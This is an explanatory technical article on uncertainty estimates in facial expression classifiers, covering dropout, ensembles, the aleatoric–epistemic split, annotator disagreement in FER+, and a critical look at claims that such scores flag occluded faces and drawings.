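# Using uncertainty estimates to find occluded faces, drawings and other poor or ambiguous inputs

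## What does it mean for a model to be uncertain about one image?

Facial expression recognition means assigning an expression, such as happiness or fear, to a picture of a face. A program that does this, called an expression classifier, usually chooses from a fixed list of labels and learns from many faces that people have already labelled. Along with its label, it can output an uncertainty score, a number that is higher when the model is less certain. Anyone who runs a classifier on thousands of pictures might use that score to decide which ones a person should look at. The simplest way is to flag every image that scores above a chosen threshold.

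Four example images could each be hard for a classifier to label. In the first, a hand covers the mouth and most of the nose. In the second, the whole face is in view but blurred because the camera moved. The third is a pencil drawing with sharp lines, which a person can read at a glance, but the classifier was trained only on photographs. The fourth is a clear, well-lit photograph of someone with wide eyes and an open mouth, which half of viewers call fear and the other half call surprise.

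Each image is difficult for a different reason. The hand hides evidence, and the blur degrades it. The drawing contains all the evidence a person needs, but in a form that the training data lacked. The wide-eyed photograph has no defect, but its evidence supports two answers. A second shot would help with the hand, a steadier camera with the blur, and more drawings in the training set with the drawing. For the wide-eyed photograph, the best output may be a report that both readings are reasonable. A single uncertainty score could rise for any of these reasons, or not rise at all, depending on how the model computes it.

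### From an image to a probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number, a logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three labels, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities are always positive and sum to one, whatever the picture shows. A classifier with labels for eight expressions and no label for "not a face" will therefore divide all the probability among the eight expressions, even when given a photograph of a teapot.

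The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the maximum probability, the largest of these numbers. The model counts as fairly sure if its top label gets 0.95, but not if it gets 0.4. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum probability to detect both wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that was absent or rare in the training data. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general baseline that other methods struggle to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel also listed the average probability their networks gave to wrong answers, to show that the maximum probability is misleading on its own. It can be far too high even when it ranks images in a useful order.

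Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same share, which is 1 bit for two labels and 3 bits for eight. The two scores can rank images differently. Suppose a classifier with eight labels gives one face 0.5 for fear and 0.5 for surprise, and gives another 0.5 for fear with the other half spread evenly over the remaining seven labels. The maximum probability is 0.5 for both faces, but the entropy is 1 bit for the first and about 2.4 bits for the second, because entropy also depends on how many labels share the rest of the probability.

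Both numbers come from one run of one network, so they don't show whether other functions that fit the training data equally well would give a different answer. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this weakness with an idealised two-class classifier trained only on data from a narrow range. The fitted function continues outside that range, where no data constrained it. At a point far away, its softmax output for one class is 1, even though many equally good fits would give a different answer there. A drawing shown to a classifier of photographs could be such an input.

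### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

One remedy is to produce several predictions for the same image and compare them. Monte Carlo dropout gets them from a single network. Dropout itself is a training technique: at each step the computer switches off a random subset of the network's units, which keeps the network from fitting the training examples too closely. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on:

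1. Run the image through the network with a random subset of units switched off, and record the probabilities.
2. Do the same again with a fresh random subset, until there are T sets of probabilities.
3. Average the T sets. The average is the prediction.
4. Measure how much the T sets differ from one another.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw smooth figures but found that about ten could give a reasonable estimate. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining. The theoretical argument is that each random subset acts like a draw from an approximate distribution over the weights that fit the training data, so the spread of the outputs reflects how much is left undetermined by those data.

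Gal and Ghahramani used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They rotated an image of the digit 1 by increasing amounts to make twelve images, and ran each one through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the middle images, a single run could give a class such as 5 a very high softmax output, but over the 100 runs that output ranged across almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. Gal and Ghahramani argue that a model should pass such an image to a person to label.

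A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five by default. The networks are trained separately on the same data, each starting from different random weights and seeing the examples in a different random order. In the paper's experiments, these two differences gave the networks enough variety. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the results worse.

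Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on unfamiliar input. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, for which no digit is correct. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose much faster as they added networks to the ensemble than as they added dropout runs, and dropout still confidently classified some letters as digits. An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training and storage of a single network.

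Both methods depend on predictions that can differ. For facial expressions, Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, first tried an approach that took less computation, keeping the main body of the network fixed and varying only the final part. The disagreement between predictions barely changed on unfamiliar images. They then retrained five whole networks, which had accuracies from 0.776 to 0.853. Averaging the five networks' predictions gave an accuracy of 0.857.

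### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

With several predictions, we can check whether each one is undecided or whether they contradict one another. The usual terms for this distinction appear in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observation, such as sensor noise or motion, and collecting more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and enough data would remove it.

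To put numbers on the two, Inoshita and Ueno use a split that they take from Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. Let $p_1, \dots, p_K$ be the predictions of K networks (or of K dropout runs) for one image, and $\bar p$ their average. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\left[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)\right]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

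Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. This difference is never negative, because averaging distributions never gives an entropy below their average entropy, and it is zero exactly when all the predictions are identical.

Two networks and two labels, fear and surprise, are enough to see how this behaves:

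| Network A (fear / surprise) | Network B (fear / surprise) | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In both of the top two rows, the averaged prediction is 0.5 for each label and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, so the two cases can't be told apart from the average alone. When both networks output 0.5, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. When they are nearly certain of opposite answers, the average entropy is only 0.08 bits and the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. In the third row, one network is undecided and the other is confident, so the uncertainty is a mixture of both kinds.

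The bottom row matters most for finding bad images this way. Both networks output 0.99 for fear, so every uncertainty score is close to zero, and the scores would be just as low if the face clearly showed surprise instead. Networks trained on the same photographs can make the same mistake with the same confidence, and no formula applied to their outputs will reveal it.

The wide-eyed photograph should resemble the top row, since each network ought to divide its probability between fear and surprise. The drawing should resemble the second row, because nothing in training forced the networks to treat drawings alike. The hand over the face may produce both kinds of uncertainty. No amount of training data will show what is behind the hand, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric, but if hands over faces were rare in the training data, the networks may also respond to the hand in different ways,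 which makes it epistemic as well. Much the same is true of blur. Real networks may not behave as the definitions suggest. Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, found a drawing among the images with the highest aleatoric scores, and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that on ordinary photographs the two parts mostly rise and fall together.

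### Learned variance

Some models that read faces output a quantity instead of a label, for instance how pleasant an expression looks on a numerical scale. For such tasks (regression, in statistical terms) a network can learn to output its own error estimate. It produces two numbers for each image, a prediction $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises the following loss, where $y$ is the correct value:

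$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, without a constant. The first term is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so a large variance reduces the effect of a large error. The second term increases with the variance. If the prediction for an image is off by 2, the loss is 2.0 with a variance of 1, about 1.2 with a variance of 4, and 2.3 with a variance of 100. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 here. If the prediction is off by only 0.1, the loss is about 0.7 with a variance of 4 and −1.8 with a variance of 0.01.

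The network learns which kinds of image tended to have large errors during training and assigns those a high variance, but it cannot determine its actual error on a new image. Kendall and Gal point out that training needs no uncertainty labels, because the network learns the variance indirectly through the loss, and that the logarithm keeps it from assigning a high variance to every image. They interpret dividing by the variance as reducing the influence of noisy examples.

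A learned variance corresponds to the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. To include the epistemic part, Kendall and Gal run the network repeatedly with dropout and add the average of the predicted variances to the variance of the predictions $\mu$ across runs. They extend the idea to classification by adding Gaussian noise of a learned size to the logits before the softmax. They also state that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. This limit applies to the drawing, because a network trained without drawings was never penalized for its errors on them, so the loss did not push it to assign them a high variance.

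### FER+ and annotator disagreement

To check whether an aleatoric score picks out ambiguous expressions, researchers need a record of which expressions are ambiguous. Much of the research on this uses FER+, a relabelled version of an older collection called FER. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues describe how they made it in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016). The faces in FER came from web searches with emotion-related keywords, and its original labels were only about 65% accurate. When relabelling the images, Barsoum and colleagues first stopped as soon as two paid online workers gave the same answer, but the labels were not good enough. They then had ten workers label each image with one of eight expressions: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt.

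The pictures are greyscale and measure 48 by 48 pixels, which *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) calls very low resolution, so a "clear" face in FER+ is clear only compared with the others. The label file on the *FER+* GitHub page has columns for the votes on each expression and two more for "unknown" and "not a face". Researchers sometimes leave out the images for which one of those two received the most votes, as the comparative study did, so their tests lack some of the images that a flag is supposed to find.

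There are several ways to summarize the disagreement among ten annotators' votes as one number. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of votes for expression $c$. This is the chance that two votes drawn at random with replacement differ. Inoshita and Ueno use one minus the largest share, and also the entropy of the votes. A face with five votes for fear and five for surprise scores 0.5 on the first two measures. If five people vote for fear and the other five each choose a different expression, one minus the largest share is still 0.5, but the chance that two votes differ rises to 0.7. The choice of measure therefore affects which faces count as the most disputed.

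Votes are an imperfect record of ambiguity. Barsoum and colleagues note that crowd workers earn little and have more reason to finish quickly than to look carefully, so some of the disagreement comes from carelessness. Ten votes is also a small sample. On 10,000 images, the majority among three workers matched the majority among all ten only 46% of the time, and the majority among seven matched it just over 80% of the time. Votes also don't show why people disagreed, since a hand over the mouth can divide viewers as well as an ambiguous face can.

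The best network that Barsoum and colleagues trained often confused the two expressions in the fear-or-surprise photograph. It labelled 29% of the fear images as surprise and only 52% as fear, but it labelled just 1.4% of the surprise images as fear. These errors are measured against the majority vote, so they do not prove that the human votes were split, but they do show that this pair of expressions is hard for a classifier to tell apart.

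### Measuring how good a score is

Researchers judge uncertainty scores mainly by three measures, which answer different questions.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when there is a definite group of images to find, such as covered faces among uncovered ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen target image scores higher than a randomly chosen other image. Suppose two covered faces score 0.9 and 0.4, and three uncovered ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The covered face scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how rare the targets are, so if only one face in a thousand is covered, most of the flagged images can be false alarms even when the AUROC is good.

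Rank correlation suits a target that comes in degrees, such as annotator disagreement. It compares the order of the images by uncertainty score with their order by disagreement. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no consistent relation and −1 means the reverse order. Some studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, so the two measures are not interchangeable. When many images have identical votes, as often happens with ten voters, the ranking by disagreement contains ties. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that these ties keep the best achievable rank correlation below 1.

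A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it correctly labels 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 has a gap of 0.2.

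A score can be well calibrated and still be useless for flagging. A classifier that is right 85% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.85 for every image has no calibration error, but its scores cannot separate one image from another. Conversely, a badly overconfident model sometimes still gives its worst images the lowest confidence, which makes its scores useful for flagging. With expressions, calibration also depends on what counts as a right answer. Researchers can take the majority vote as the truth or, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues did, compare the prediction with each person's vote separately. If six people in ten voted for fear and a classifier gives fear 0.6, its confidence is too low when judged by the majority vote but exactly right when judged by the individual votes.

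## Where does the claim about occluded faces and drawings come from?

An early source is a 2019 workshop paper in which Ghandeharioun and colleagues used uncertainty scores to explain how an expression classifier behaved. They ranked face images by score and printed some from each end. A face covered by hands and a drawing were among the images with the highest aleatoric uncertainty, and the paper presented both as examples of low image quality.

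Earlier that year, *Uncertainty modeling in affective computing* (Ghandeharioun, Jou and colleagues, 2019) had described techniques for predicting aleatoric, epistemic and annotation uncertainty from a picture of a face. The workshop study tested whether aleatoric uncertainty could stand in for annotator disagreement, and had no separate score for annotation uncertainty. Ghandeharioun's doctoral thesis, *Towards Human-Centered Optimality Criteria* (2021), gave a fuller account of the same experiments.

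### A small classifier on a frozen face recogniser

The first of the classifier's two parts is a face-recognition network, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained to identify the people in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of celebrity photographs. Such a network learns to ignore whatever changes while the person stays the same, including their expression, so its last layers are a poor source of information about emotion. The researchers compared features from six layers. The best layer gave a validation accuracy of 55.75%, and the other five gave roughly 50% to 54%. They froze the network at the best layer so that training on expressions could not change it.

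They put two hidden layers of 128 units each on top of the frozen network and trained these on the votes in FER+, a set of small greyscale faces with about ten labels per image. A baseline version runs once per image. The other version, UncNet, applies dropout before each of the 128-unit layers and leaves it on during testing. They then split the entropy of the averaged prediction into its aleatoric and epistemic parts in the usual way.

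Dropout doesn't affect the frozen part of the network, which limits what the epistemic score can detect. All the runs start from the same fixed features and can differ only in how the small layers process them. If the frozen network turns a drawing into features that look like those of an ordinary photograph of a frowning face, every run will start from that mistake, and their predictions may well agree. Inoshita and Ueno had a similar problem years later, when they varied only the final part of their network.

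### How well the scores tracked disagreement and mistakes

Across the test images, aleatoric uncertainty had a Pearson correlation of 0.301 with annotator disagreement, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn votes for the same image differ. A linear relationship therefore accounts for about 9% of the variance in disagreement. With about 3,600 images, the correlation is clearly larger than chance would produce, but it is weak for choosing individual images. If both quantities followed a bell curve, about 38% of the images in the top quarter for aleatoric uncertainty would also be in the top quarter for disagreement, compared with 25% of images chosen at random.

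Epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of −0.027 with disagreement, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ghandeharioun read this as support for the split, since what a model has not learned need not be related to what people dispute. But an epistemic score that was mostly noise would give the same result, so the correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The study also tested selective prediction, where a model answers only the inputs it is surest about. It withheld the quarter of test images with the highest scores and measured accuracy on the rest, counting a label as right if it matched the annotators' most common choice. The last column of the table is calculated from the other accuracies.

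| Version and images withheld | Accuracy on the images answered | Accuracy on the quarter withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, none withheld | 54.8% | – |
| Dropout, none withheld | 56.9% | – |
| Dropout, highest epistemic quarter withheld | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| Dropout, highest aleatoric quarter withheld | 62.5% | 40.3% |
| Dropout, highest total quarter withheld | 62.3% | 40.8% |

Aleatoric uncertainty found mistakes. A person who reviewed the withheld quarter would find a wrong label on about six images in ten, compared with just over four in ten for images chosen at random. Epistemic uncertainty hardly helped, and with around 900 images in the withheld quarter, the difference between 55.4% and 57.5% accuracy could easily be chance. These accuracies all come from a single run, and Ghandeharioun left confidence bounds for future work.

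The classifier was also weak. It mislabeled more than four faces in ten, far more than even the least accurate of the five whole networks that Inoshita and Ueno trained. With that many errors, many were on clear, uncovered faces, so a score that picks out the errors won't necessarily pick out bad images.

### The example images

The images with the lowest aleatoric scores show stereotypical expressions, on which annotators agreed almost unanimously. Most are happy faces. Ghandeharioun suggests this is because happiness is the second most common label in the data, after neutral, and because a smile has a typical arrangement of eyes, mouth and teeth. The images with the highest scores are faces with no agreed expression, the covered face and the drawing.

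The score probably depends partly on how hard an expression is to label. A broad smile with a hand over the eyes might get a low score because the mouth is enough to determine the label, while a clear photograph of a slightly sad face might get a high one. That would be reasonable for finding ambiguous expressions, but it would cause both misses and false alarms in a search for covered faces.

The images with the highest epistemic scores include dark-skinned faces, a very brightly lit image and a face that isn't turned to the camera. The last of these scored high even though annotators had unanimously labelled it neutral. Ghandeharioun attributes the scores to the face recogniser's training data, CASIA-WebFace. This dataset contains celebrities whom the film database IMDb lists as active between 1940 and 2014. Most of them are white, and the preparation of the images favoured frontal views.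 The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, for example by retraining the recogniser on more varied faces.

All of these examples were chosen for their extreme scores. Nobody labelled the test images as covered or uncovered, or as drawings or photographs, so there is no way to calculate the detection rate (the share of covered faces that scored high) or the false-alarm rate (the share of clear photographs that scored just as high). The study therefore has no AUROC for either kind of image.

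Even a useless score can produce a few good examples. Suppose that 5% of the images in a collection show covered faces and that a program gives every image a random score. The ten highest-scoring images will include at least one covered face about 40% of the time. If we would also have noticed drawings, blur, glare and odd angles, and 20% of the images have at least one of these peculiarities, the chance that the top ten include one rises to 89%. The aleatoric score in this study was better than random at finding mistakes, so its top images are probably not a random draw. But we can't tell from the examples how much better than random it was at finding hands or drawings.

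Ghandeharioun acknowledges part of this. The proposals for future work include labelling attributes such as pose or skin tone with other classifiers to check the patterns in the images quantitatively, and testing whether a second model can predict the uncertainty scores better than chance, in case they are artefacts of the random sampling. The thesis nevertheless concludes that aleatoric uncertainty "can identify low quality inputs or more subjective samples". The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *UncNet*, similarly states that the scores can identify difficult and subjective training samples. Even at face value, that statement supports cleaning up a data set more directly than screening new images, because it concerns training images.

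### Why was the drawing on the aleatoric side?

By the usual definitions, the drawing is an example of epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty. A classifier that struggles with a clear drawing most likely does so because it has seen few drawings. The study uses the same reasoning for its epistemic examples, attributing the scores of dark-skinned and non-frontal faces to their rarity in the training data.

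There are at least three possible explanations. The frozen network may have given every dropout run the same vague features, so that each run spread its probability over the expressions in a similar way. That would produce a high average entropy and little disagreement between runs. FER+ may also contain enough drawings that this one was familiar to the small layers but hard to classify. Or the drawing's expression may have been ambiguous, and the score had nothing to do with it being a drawing. We can't choose between these explanations with one drawing and no comparison image. It would help to compare a photograph and a drawing of the same expression, with similar votes for both.

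The very bright image is puzzling in the opposite way. Overexposure destroys detail, which would normally count as aleatoric uncertainty, yet this image was on the epistemic side. That placement isn't necessarily wrong, because strong lighting may also have been rare in the training data. Still, these examples give little support for using the two scores to separate damaged images from unfamiliar ones.

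### Total uncertainty as a stand-in for calibration

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also claimed that total uncertainty is a suitable surrogate for calibration, meaning that it indicates how far to trust the model's confidence. If this were right, a flag would mark images where that confidence is misleading, as well as images that are hard to label.

The evidence is a correlation of 0.884 between total uncertainty and the Brier score. (The correlations for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were 0.880 and 0.710.) The Brier score of one prediction is its squared distance from the answer:

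$$B = \sum_{c=1}^{C} (p_c - y_c)^2$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to label $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the label the annotator chose and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored each person's vote separately, so an image with ten votes contributes ten scores.

Consider a model whose confidence is perfect. Whenever it outputs the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$, annotators choose label $k$ with probability exactly $p_k$. If the annotator chooses $k$, the score is

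$$B_k = (1-p_k)^2 + \sum_{c \neq k} p_c^2 = 1 - 2p_k + \sum_{c} p_c^2$$

Averaging over the labels, each weighted by its probability, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[B] = \sum_k p_k \left(1 - 2p_k + \sum_c p_c^2\right) = 1 - 2\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_c p_c^2 = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

This quantity is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels have the same share, just like entropy:

| Prediction | Entropy (bits) | Expected Brier score with perfect calibration |
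|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Eight equal shares | 3.00 | 0.875 |

With two labels, the expected Brier score always rises when entropy rises. With more labels, one can occasionally rise while the other falls, but they generally rise together. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so it will correlate strongly with the Brier score even when the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

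Real models are not perfect, so let $q_c$ be the actual share of votes for label $c$. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[B] = \left(1 - \sum_c q_c^2\right) + \sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2$$

The first term is the study's own measure of annotator disagreement, and only the second depends on the model. If the votes for a face are split evenly between fear and surprise, any model's expected score on it is at least 0.5.

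The correlation could mislead. Suppose that on one group of faces a classifier gives 0.5 each to fear and surprise, and the votes also split evenly. Its confidence is exactly right, its entropy is 1 bit and its Brier score is 0.5. On another group it gives happiness 0.99 and one other label 0.01, but the votes split 90% to 10%. Its entropy is only 0.08 bits and its Brier score is about 0.20. Total uncertainty and the Brier score are both higher for the first group, so a reviewer who used total uncertainty to find untrustworthy confidence would check that group, even though the classifier is overconfident on the second.

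Strictly proper scores, which a forecaster can optimise only by stating the true probabilities, measure more than calibration. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every such score splits into terms for the uncertainty of the outcome, the resolution of the forecast (how well it separates cases) and its reliability, which is the calibration part. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) derives a related split into the distance between a prediction and its calibrated version, plus an entropy term for the calibrated version. With perfect calibration, the distance is zero and only the entropy term remains. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination and allows only a relative assessment of calibration. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary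 prediction models* (2025) lists as a misconception the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration.

A more informative result in Ghandeharioun's thesis uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each prediction and the distribution of votes. This divergence is zero whenever the two distributions match, even if the votes are evenly split, so it doesn't penalise predictions just because people disagreed about the image. Its correlation was 0.591 with total uncertainty, 0.583 with aleatoric uncertainty and 0.100 with epistemic uncertainty. Predictions with high total or aleatoric uncertainty therefore tended to fit the votes less well, which supports using these scores to choose images for review. However, this result is about how accurate the probabilities are for each image, which is different from overall calibration, because a well-calibrated model can still miss the vote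 shares of many individual faces.

The thesis partly revises the claim by presenting the 0.88 result as evidence about probabilistic accuracy, but its conclusion still calls total uncertainty a surrogate for the degree of calibration. The direct measures of calibration were inconclusive. With dropout, expected calibration error fell from 2.3% to 1.9%, but the largest gap in any single bin grew from 6.2% to 10.3%. Of three further variants, one improved and two got worse. Grouping the images by uncertainty, the most direct test of the claim, also produced no conclusive pattern. Ghandeharioun attributes this to the measures' dependence on how the bins are drawn, and to training on vote shares, which had already made both versions almost perfectly calibrated. If the second explanation is right, this classifier had very little miscalibration for any uncertainty score to detect.

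## Do uncertainty scores find the expressions that people disagree about?

The weak correlation of 0.301 from 2019 came from a classifier that mislabelled more than four faces in ten, so a better network might give a better score. To improve the network, researchers have trained it to predict the size of its own errors, to give some training images less weight than others, or to learn from people's votes instead of a single label. They have tried all of these methods on faces but seldom compared the resulting scores with human votes. Inoshita and Ueno made that comparison again in 2026, but researchers more often checked whether the scores found wrong answers or wrong labels, which is a different test because a network can fail on a face that everyone reads the same way.

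### Learned variance and three raters

Foteinopoulou, Tzelepis and Patras (2021), in *Estimating continuous affect with label uncertainty*, tried the first approach on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). One of their tests used AMIGOS, a set of recordings of people watching videos. Three annotators rated each 20-second segment from −1 to 1 on both scales. For each frame, the network received ten measurements of facial muscle movement. It learned to predict a variance as well as the average of the three ratings, but it never received the individual ratings.

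For people left out of training, the learned variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.34 with the variance of the three arousal ratings and 0.31 with that of the valence ratings. In a linear fit, it therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in disagreement about arousal and 10% for valence. This is close to the 2019 result, although the data, network and measure of disagreement were different.

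The loss is the one that Kendall and Gal used, except that it grows more slowly when a prediction is off by more than 1. Foteinopoulou and colleagues interpret the variance as uncertainty in the label rather than in the prediction, but training still pushes it towards the squared gap between the two. Suppose the ratings of a segment have a true variance of $s^2$. The average $y$ of three independent ratings then has a variance of $s^2/3$, and the expected squared gap is

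$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\mu)^2\right] = \frac{s^2}{3} + b^2$$

where $\mu$ is the prediction and $b$ is its distance from the average rating that a very large group would give. A segment can get a high variance because people disagree about it or because the network predicts that sort of segment badly. If the second term is large enough, a segment on which all three annotators agree will score higher than a disputed one.

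### How the number of votes limits the correlation

The weakness may come partly from the human ratings, because three ratings give only a rough estimate of how much people disagree. If the ratings of a segment follow a normal distribution, the sample variance of three ratings has a standard deviation as large as the true variance.

The same thing happens with votes for expressions. Suppose 80% of people would call a face fear and the rest would call it surprise. Three voters will all agree 52% of the time, which makes the face look undisputed. The other 48% of the time they will split two to one, and two votes drawn with replacement from those three will have a 0.44 chance of differing. The face is the same in both cases, so no score computed from the image could predict which result it gets.

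This sets a limit on the correlation. Call the average result over many repeated groups of voters the expected disagreement of an image. Even a score that matched it perfectly could reach only

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of expected disagreement across images}}{\text{variance of measured disagreement across images}}}$$

The denominator includes the luck of who happened to vote, so it shrinks as the number of voters grows. As an example, take a collection of faces that people call either fear or surprise, in which every true split from 0% to 100% is equally common:

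| Votes per image | Highest achievable correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

A different mix of faces would give different limits. For three normally distributed ratings on a continuous scale, the limit is always below 0.71. It is 0.58 if the standard deviation of the true variance across segments equals its mean. Under that assumption, the 0.34 for arousal is more than half the limit, and the learned variance follows true disagreement better than the raw figure suggests.

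Sampling error is a weaker explanation for the 2019 study's result, because its faces had about ten votes each. If the limit there was near 0.76, sampling error explains only a small part of the gap between 0.301 and 1. More votes would reduce sampling error in future tests, but people would still change their own answers from one day to the next.

### Tests without several ratings per image

AffectNet contains more than a million faces from the web. People labelled about 440,000 of them with expression, valence and arousal. The dataset does not provide several people's ratings of the same image, so Foteinopoulou and colleagues looked for images whose labels contradict each other. For example, they counted a face labelled happy but with negative arousal as noisy. In the evaluation set, they found 141 noisy images and 3,858 consistent ones.

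The average predicted variance for valence was 0.0872 on the noisy images and 0.0787 on the consistent ones. For arousal it was 0.0820 and 0.0775. Only the valence difference passes the usual 5% threshold in a one-sided test (p = 0.025 for valence, p = 0.18 for arousal). If there were no relationship, chance would produce an arousal difference at least this large nearly one time in five. Foteinopoulou and colleagues still argue that the arousal result shows a weak relationship, because it would pass at 80% confidence.

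Even the valence difference is too small to be much use for flagging. The paper's table labels each group's spread a standard deviation, but the figures roughly match the test results only if they are variances. If they are variances and the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.54 for valence and 0.52 for arousal, barely better than chance. Contradictory labels are also a poor measure of disagreement. One careless annotator can produce a contradiction on an obvious face, and the wide-eyed photograph may have fully consistent labels.

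A much larger test of uncertainty in valence and arousal comes from Tellamekala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025), in *xTrace*, who describe a video tool from the company Blueskeye AI. The tool outputs aleatoric, epistemic and combined uncertainty in a single run, without dropout or an ensemble. Its developers trained it on 400,000 short clips and tested it on 50,000 others, all from an in-house collection. They then sorted the test examples by combined uncertainty:

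| Examples tested | Average valence error | Average arousal error |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the lowest uncertainty | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Quarter with the highest uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Both scales run from −1 to 1. Errors in the most uncertain quarter are more than two and a half times as large as those in the least uncertain quarter, so the score helps in deciding when to trust a prediction. It is still unclear whether the score also finds expressions that people disagree about. At least three people rated each of 30,000 clips, so a comparison was possible. Tellamekala and colleagues used the ratings to judge the quality of the labels and the size of the tool's errors, but did not report how the ratings related to the uncertainty scores.

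### Weights that discount training images

Another group of methods began as a way to train on bad labels. *Self-Cure Network*, from Wang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Suppressing Uncertainties for Large-Scale Facial Expression Recognition*, computes a weight between 0 and 1 from the features of each image and multiplies the logits by it before the softmax. A low weight pushes the probabilities towards equal shares. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the given label, so the effect of the weight depends on whether that label agrees with the prediction. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the losses are:

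| Given label | Loss with weight 1 | Loss with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The first, which the network favours | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| The third, which it considers least likely | 2.41 | 1.31 |

A low weight therefore helps when the given label conflicts with the prediction and hurts when they agree. Training lowers the weights of images that resemble those whose labels conflicted with the prediction.

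Two further steps use these weights. The first splits each batch of training images into the 70% with the highest weights and the 30% with the lowest, and adds a penalty unless the groups' average weights differ by at least 0.15, so some images get low weights even if every face in the batch is clear and every label is right. The second step starts at the tenth pass through the data. It changes the label of an image in the low-weight group to the one to which the network assigns the highest probability, if that probability exceeds the given label's by more than 0.2.

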